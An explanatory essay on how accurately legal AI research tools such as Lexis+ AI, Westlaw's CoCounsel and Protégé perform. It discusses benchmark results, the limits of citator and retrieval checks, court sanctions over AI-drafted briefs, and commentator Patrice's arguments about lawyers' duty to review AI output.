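The Stanford rates are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that LexisNexis has replaced Lexis+ AI with Protégé and that Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel for Westlaw in August 2025. GPT-4 is several generations old.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, has done the most relevant work since. Its first legal report, in February 2025, tested products including Harvey and CoCounsel, but not on legal research. Its second report, *VLAIR* (2025), covered legal research that October. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Vals also had practicing lawyers answer the questions without generative AI, a human comparison that the Stanford study lacked.

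LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports accuracy scores of 81% for Counsel Stack, 80% each for Alexi and ChatGPT, and 79% for Midpage, compared with an average of 71% for the lawyers. ChatGPT, which could search the web, matched the specialist products on accuracy but scored six points below their average on the quality of its sources. Questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction were harder for everyone except ChatGPT.

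The models have certainly improved, but comparing GPT-4's 49% in the Stanford test with ChatGPT's 80% in the Vals test doesn't show that the problem has mostly gone away. The two tests used different questions, and Vals gave partial credit, while the Stanford graders put each answer into a single category. Vals also made the task easier by telling the products which jurisdiction's law to search. The lawyers may have lost marks because their shorter answers sometimes left out points on the grading list.

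The bigger problem is that Vals tests only products whose makers agree, and it lets them withdraw before publication. LawSites reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and that their rival vLex withdrew. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted in its headline that the market leaders were absent. Only a year earlier, Dahn had said that Thomson Reuters was involved in two joint efforts to benchmark legal AI. The Vals results suggest that a good research tool could now outscore a lawyer working without AI, but they do not show whether Protégé, CoCounsel or Harvey does.

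Above the Law appears to have republished the LawSites article on these results, judging by a copy on Xira. Patrice did not write it and is not known to have commented on either Vals report.

The public evidence from 2026 on the current Westlaw product includes an April 3 ruling by the Sixth Circuit, *United States v. Farris*. According to LLRX, the court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. One brief cannot establish an error rate, and the lawyer who filed it could also have caught the mistakes.

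## What can retrieval guarantee, and what does Patrice say is left to the lawyer?

Before relying on an AI answer in court, a lawyer needs to know that the cited case exists, that it is still good law, that it supports the statement and that nothing important is missing. Retrieval helps with all four, but a simple lookup can settle only whether the case exists. A citator can do much of the checking on whether it is still good law. Whether the case supports the statement and whether anything is missing depend on how well the model processed its sources and how carefully the lawyer reads them afterward. Patrice has held lawyers responsible for that review since at least 2024, and by 2026 he had begun to worry about whether they would have the time and attention for it.

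### Whether the case exists

A program can link a citation to the database without legal judgment, because it only has to find a matching record. This catches invented cases, as long as the software checks every citation and the answer doesn't draw on sources outside the database. Software can also check quotations by searching the cited opinion for the exact words.

But a tool can cite a real case and still give a useless answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision by a different judge in Virginia. The researchers think the search probably matched the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short order. The citation met LexisNexis's narrow promise, but the tool should have answered that no such judge exists.

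### Whether it is still good law

Citators sum up a case's later treatment in a symbol. In KeyCite, Westlaw's citator, a red flag means at least one point of law in the case no longer stands. The lawyer still has to find out whether that point matters to the question at hand. A favorable symbol can mislead too, as Lexis+ AI's answer to a question about abortion law shows.

In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court tested abortion restrictions by asking whether they placed an "undue burden" on the patient. The Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), and the correct test became rational basis review, which is much easier for a state to satisfy. Lexis+ AI still gave the undue burden standard, with a linked citation to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. *Reynolds* described the *Casey* standard,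 and the model relied on that description as if it were current law.

Both mechanical checks gave the right result for *Reynolds*, which was in the database and had a positive symbol from Shepard's. The answer was wrong because *Reynolds* took its rule from *Casey*, which *Dobbs* had overruled. To catch the error from the sources, a lawyer would have to open *Reynolds*, see where the rule came from and look up *Casey*. Most American lawyers would have caught this one anyway, because *Dobbs* is so famous, but the same mistake in an obscure area of tax law could easily go unnoticed. The researchers ran this question as an early trial and left it out of their results.

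A vendor could run the citator on every case that a cited passage mentions, which would have turned up *Casey*. But judges often discuss overruled cases, sometimes to explain that they no longer apply, so a lawyer or a model would have to decide which warnings mattered. Even that might not be enough, because in another answer Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overruled it.

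Westlaw's tool, by contrast, sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software wrote the answer first, added citations afterward and left out any case with a red flag. In one answer, an uncited exception to a rule about courts of equity matched the wording of a Missouri appeals decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue. If the researchers are right, the filter made the answer more dangerous, because the overruled rule stayed in the answer without its citation.

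Citators may soon rely more on AI. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* that the legal software company Filevine has launched an "AI-native" citator, which its chief executive says performs at least as well as the two established ones. If a model decides how a later case treated an earlier one, the citator can also misread a holding.

### Whether it supports the statement

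Westlaw's tool made a clearer mistake about bankruptcy law. It wrote that a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes certain deadlines for complaints about whether a debt survives bankruptcy "jurisdictional", meaning that a court cannot excuse a late filing. Rule 4007 contains no such paragraph. The legal point is probably wrong too, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that deadlines under a related rule are not jurisdictional.

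The false statement seems to have come from a real but probably outdated 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the search had retrieved. The model presented that court's view as the text of the rule. Checking whether the rule exists would not have caught the error, because Rule 4007 does exist. A check for exact quotations would also have missed it if the answer only paraphrased the supposed paragraph. A lawyer would have found the problem within minutes by reading the rule, but without reading it might have told a creditor to give up on a late complaint that a judge could still have accepted.

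Magesh and colleagues compared the retrieved documents with the answers to find the probable causes of the hallucinations. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's, while poor retrieval contributed to 20% and 47%, respectively. The categories overlap, and both products have changed since, but the figures suggest that better search would have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw's tool, which often found relevant material and then misread it.

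A second model can check the first. In a 2026 column, the law firm Steptoe recommends retrieving the full text of every source and having another model compare each quotation and claim with it. The second model needs that text. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve a brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but the fabrications remained. A California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations were invented and sanctioned the lawyer $10,000. Even with the sources, the second model may misread a difficult opinion in the same way as the first.

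### Whether anything important is missing

Links and citator symbols cover only the sources that appear in an answer, so they don't show whether the search ranked a better case too low.

One bar exam question in the Stanford test asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash. The legal issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. To search well, the software first had to identify the issue, which is a large part of what a lawyer would be asking it to do. A citator helps a little, because it lists later decisions that cite a known case. But if the search misses a whole line of cases, the lawyer has no case from that line to look up in the citator.

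Because partial answers could pass the Stanford test, a tool could do well and still leave out the case an opponent would use to win.

In Above the Law's *Maybe We've Got The Artificial Intelligence In Law 'Problem' All Wrong* (2024), Patrice recalled his earlier objection to research tools that look for the "right" answer: that answer might not be in the lawyer's or the client's best interest. An advocate may need the minority view, or a weak precedent that leaves room for a new argument. An answer that accurately states the majority rule could leave both out.

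Another article, *Legal AI Might Be Accurate... And Still Not Right*, goes further, calling accurate but incomplete answers arguably more dangerous than hallucinations. It is known only through an aggregator, and whether Patrice wrote it is unconfirmed.

### What Patrice expects of lawyers

In the same 2024 article, Patrice refused to call fake citations an "AI problem". He argued that lawyers have to check their citations whether a mistake comes from ChatGPT or a summer associate. He took up a remark by David Rosen, chief executive of the legal software company Catylex, that AI is more like a human than a machine. On this view, its faults are sloppiness, eagerness to please and a habit of jumping to conclusions. Patrice wanted tools that would process huge amounts of information and leave lawyers to "digest and evaluate" it.

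Patrice was right about who is responsible, but the choice of technology still matters because it can affect how carefully a lawyer reads. A polished answer with working links is easier to trust than a messy one.

Patrice made much the same point in August 2026, in Above the Law's *Agentic AI And The QWERTY Problem*. Vendors often promise a "human in the loop", meaning a person reviews the software's work. Patrice replied that "it matters where in the loop the human finds themselves". When software runs a task from start to finish, the lawyer may see only the final draft. He thinks people edit clean copy more lightly than rough work, and that a log of the software's steps won't help much if a tired lawyer has to read it at midnight. He cited no study of lawyers to support this, but it is plausible.

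Patrice also worried about errors building on one another. In his example of a ten-step task, each step is 95% reliable. If the steps fail independently, all ten will go right only about 60% of the time. Checks between steps would raise that figure. Patrice added that researchers have found that models do worse after their own earlier mistakes, which would lower it, though he noted that they think larger models can overcome the problem. The 95% is an illustration, and he gave no measured rate for any legal product.

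Patrice recommends slowing down. He argued that a 30-minute edit of an AI brief cannot replace a week in which four lawyers read it 30 times between them, because ideas come to people while they are not working on the draft. He wrote that lawyers should keep using AI but protect the time for editing and for corrections along the way.

Patrice had been more relaxed in December 2025, in the Protégé article that Xira reposted from Above the Law. He wrote that the user makes the final call, and that people are more likely to gain "an honest understanding" of how best to use a product if they actually use it. A lawyer can learn from experience that a tool is weak on procedural deadlines, for example, but only if someone discovers the mistakes, and a missing case may never come to light. A long run of apparently good answers could also make a lawyer less careful.

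Patrice also wrote *Greenberg Traurig And Thomson Reuters Tackle What 'Human In The Loop' Was Missing* for Above the Law that August. The headline suggests that he saw a gap in the usual promise of human review, and the summary line is positive about partnerships that design "more intuitive working relationships". The article appears to concern Thomson Reuters' announcement, *Greenberg Traurig Deploys the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's attorneys had early access to CoCounsel Legal and helped test it during a four-year collaboration. They had more chance than most customers to learn its weaknesses, but the announcement is a press release, which is poor evidence that they did.

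### Does checking cancel the time saved?

One could reply to Patrice that a lawyer who has to check everything might as well do the research. Magesh and colleagues similarly argue that lawyers must either verify every claim and citation by hand, which undercuts the promised efficiency, or rely on a tool whose risks they don't know and neglect their professional duties.

A lawyer can confirm that a case exists in seconds, and looking it up in a citator takes little longer. To find out whether the case supports the statement it's cited for, the lawyer has to read it, but a careful lawyer would have done that anyway. Checking for omissions takes the most time, because the lawyer has to redo at least part of the search.

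Suppose a lawyer normally spends ten hours on a memo, with four for finding cases, three for reading them and three for writing. If software does the finding and writing almost instantly, the lawyer still reads for three hours and saves seven. Repeating the whole search reduces the saving to three hours, and editing the draft reduces it further. So checking needn't cancel the benefit, but it can easily use up more than half the time saved.

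The researchers suggest using the tools as the first step of research "rather than the last word". This makes sense because the lawyer then reads the cases to learn the law and checks the AI answer in the process.

Patrice accepts that review takes time and thinks refusing to use AI would be a disservice to clients. But he doesn't estimate how much of the time AI saves would remain after review, and a review as thorough as his week-long example would leave very little. He admits that financial incentives discourage such review: clients will ask why the work takes so long, firms will want lawyers to move on to the next bill, and managers won't want to pay for more reviewers after spending so much on software. He offers no way to change those incentives, which is the biggest weakness in his argument.

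### Two cases about faulty briefs

In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit ruled in April 2026 on a brief prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading legal arguments, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The attorney had left "staff" to supervise the AI's work, and the court held that this fell short of an attorney's duties. A guarantee that the citations were real would not have helped, though a simple text comparison could have caught the false quotations.

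The court blamed the attorney for failing to verify AI output and connected CoCounsel with the brief. *Farris* is therefore fairly strong evidence that a lawyer can get into trouble with a legal-specific tool. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong inside CoCounsel, because the quoted passages don't show whether the false quotations came from the search, the model or the way staff used the product. Patrice is not known to have written about the ruling.

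The evidence about the tools is weaker still in *Lacey v. State Farm*. An attorney at the law firm Ellis George used "various AI tools" to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, who put the material into the brief, according to the sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research before filing the brief. The special master, former magistrate judge Michael Wilner, ordered the firms to pay $31,100, as Legal Newsline reported. He also struck the brief but did not sanction the individual lawyers, according to the ABA Journal.

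Wilner traced the bad research to the outline, but that doesn't establish which tool produced the fabricated cases. Steve Assie, who manages Thomson Reuters' business with large law firms, wrote in *AI in Legal* (2025) that the lawyers had used a public model for their initial research. He did not name the case, but his description matches *Lacey*. Thomson Reuters denied that its products were to blame, saying it found "no evidence" that CoCounsel or Westlaw had produced the cases. It also said that Quick Check, its tool for reviewing briefs, identified every problem with the quotations. The company may well be right, but it was investigating its own products, and the post gives no details that an outsider could check.

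Above the Law (2025) reported that nine of the 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief were wrong. The article has no confirmed byline, so it is unclear whether Patrice wrote about the case.

### How the promises have changed

LexisNexis became more careful in 2024, when it released a second version of Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues quote its statement that "our promise is not perfection"; it promised only that linked citations would be free of hallucinations. By August 2026 its advertising was much bolder. The sponsored Protégé item on Above the Law called the product "verified at every step" and said lawyers could trust its work "without exception". This claim covers all of the product's work, not just its citations, but it is harder to test. The advertisement did not explain who or what does the verifying, or what counts as a failure.

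Thomson Reuters, by contrast, softened its claim. In 2023 it said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, but in the 2025 post about the California sanctions, Assie conceded that no AI system is entirely free from possible inaccuracies. Thomson Reuters also tells lawyers that professional conduct rules require them to supervise AI as they would a human assistant.

The company calls the rebuilt CoCounsel of 2026 "fiduciary-grade". Steptoe reports that the company defines this as software that starts from verified legal content, links every citation to a source the lawyer can read, and shows enough of its reasoning for the lawyer to inspect. The name overstates what the company promises, because a fiduciary has a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, and in a lawsuit the lawyer has that duty to the client, whatever software the lawyer uses. Above the Law also covered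 the announcement, but the post that Legal Tech Monitor (2026) excerpted appears to be by another contributor, so it shouldn't count as Patrice's view.

The new promise is more useful than a claim to avoid hallucinations because it gives lawyers a practical way to find mistakes, as long as they read the sources and the reasoning.
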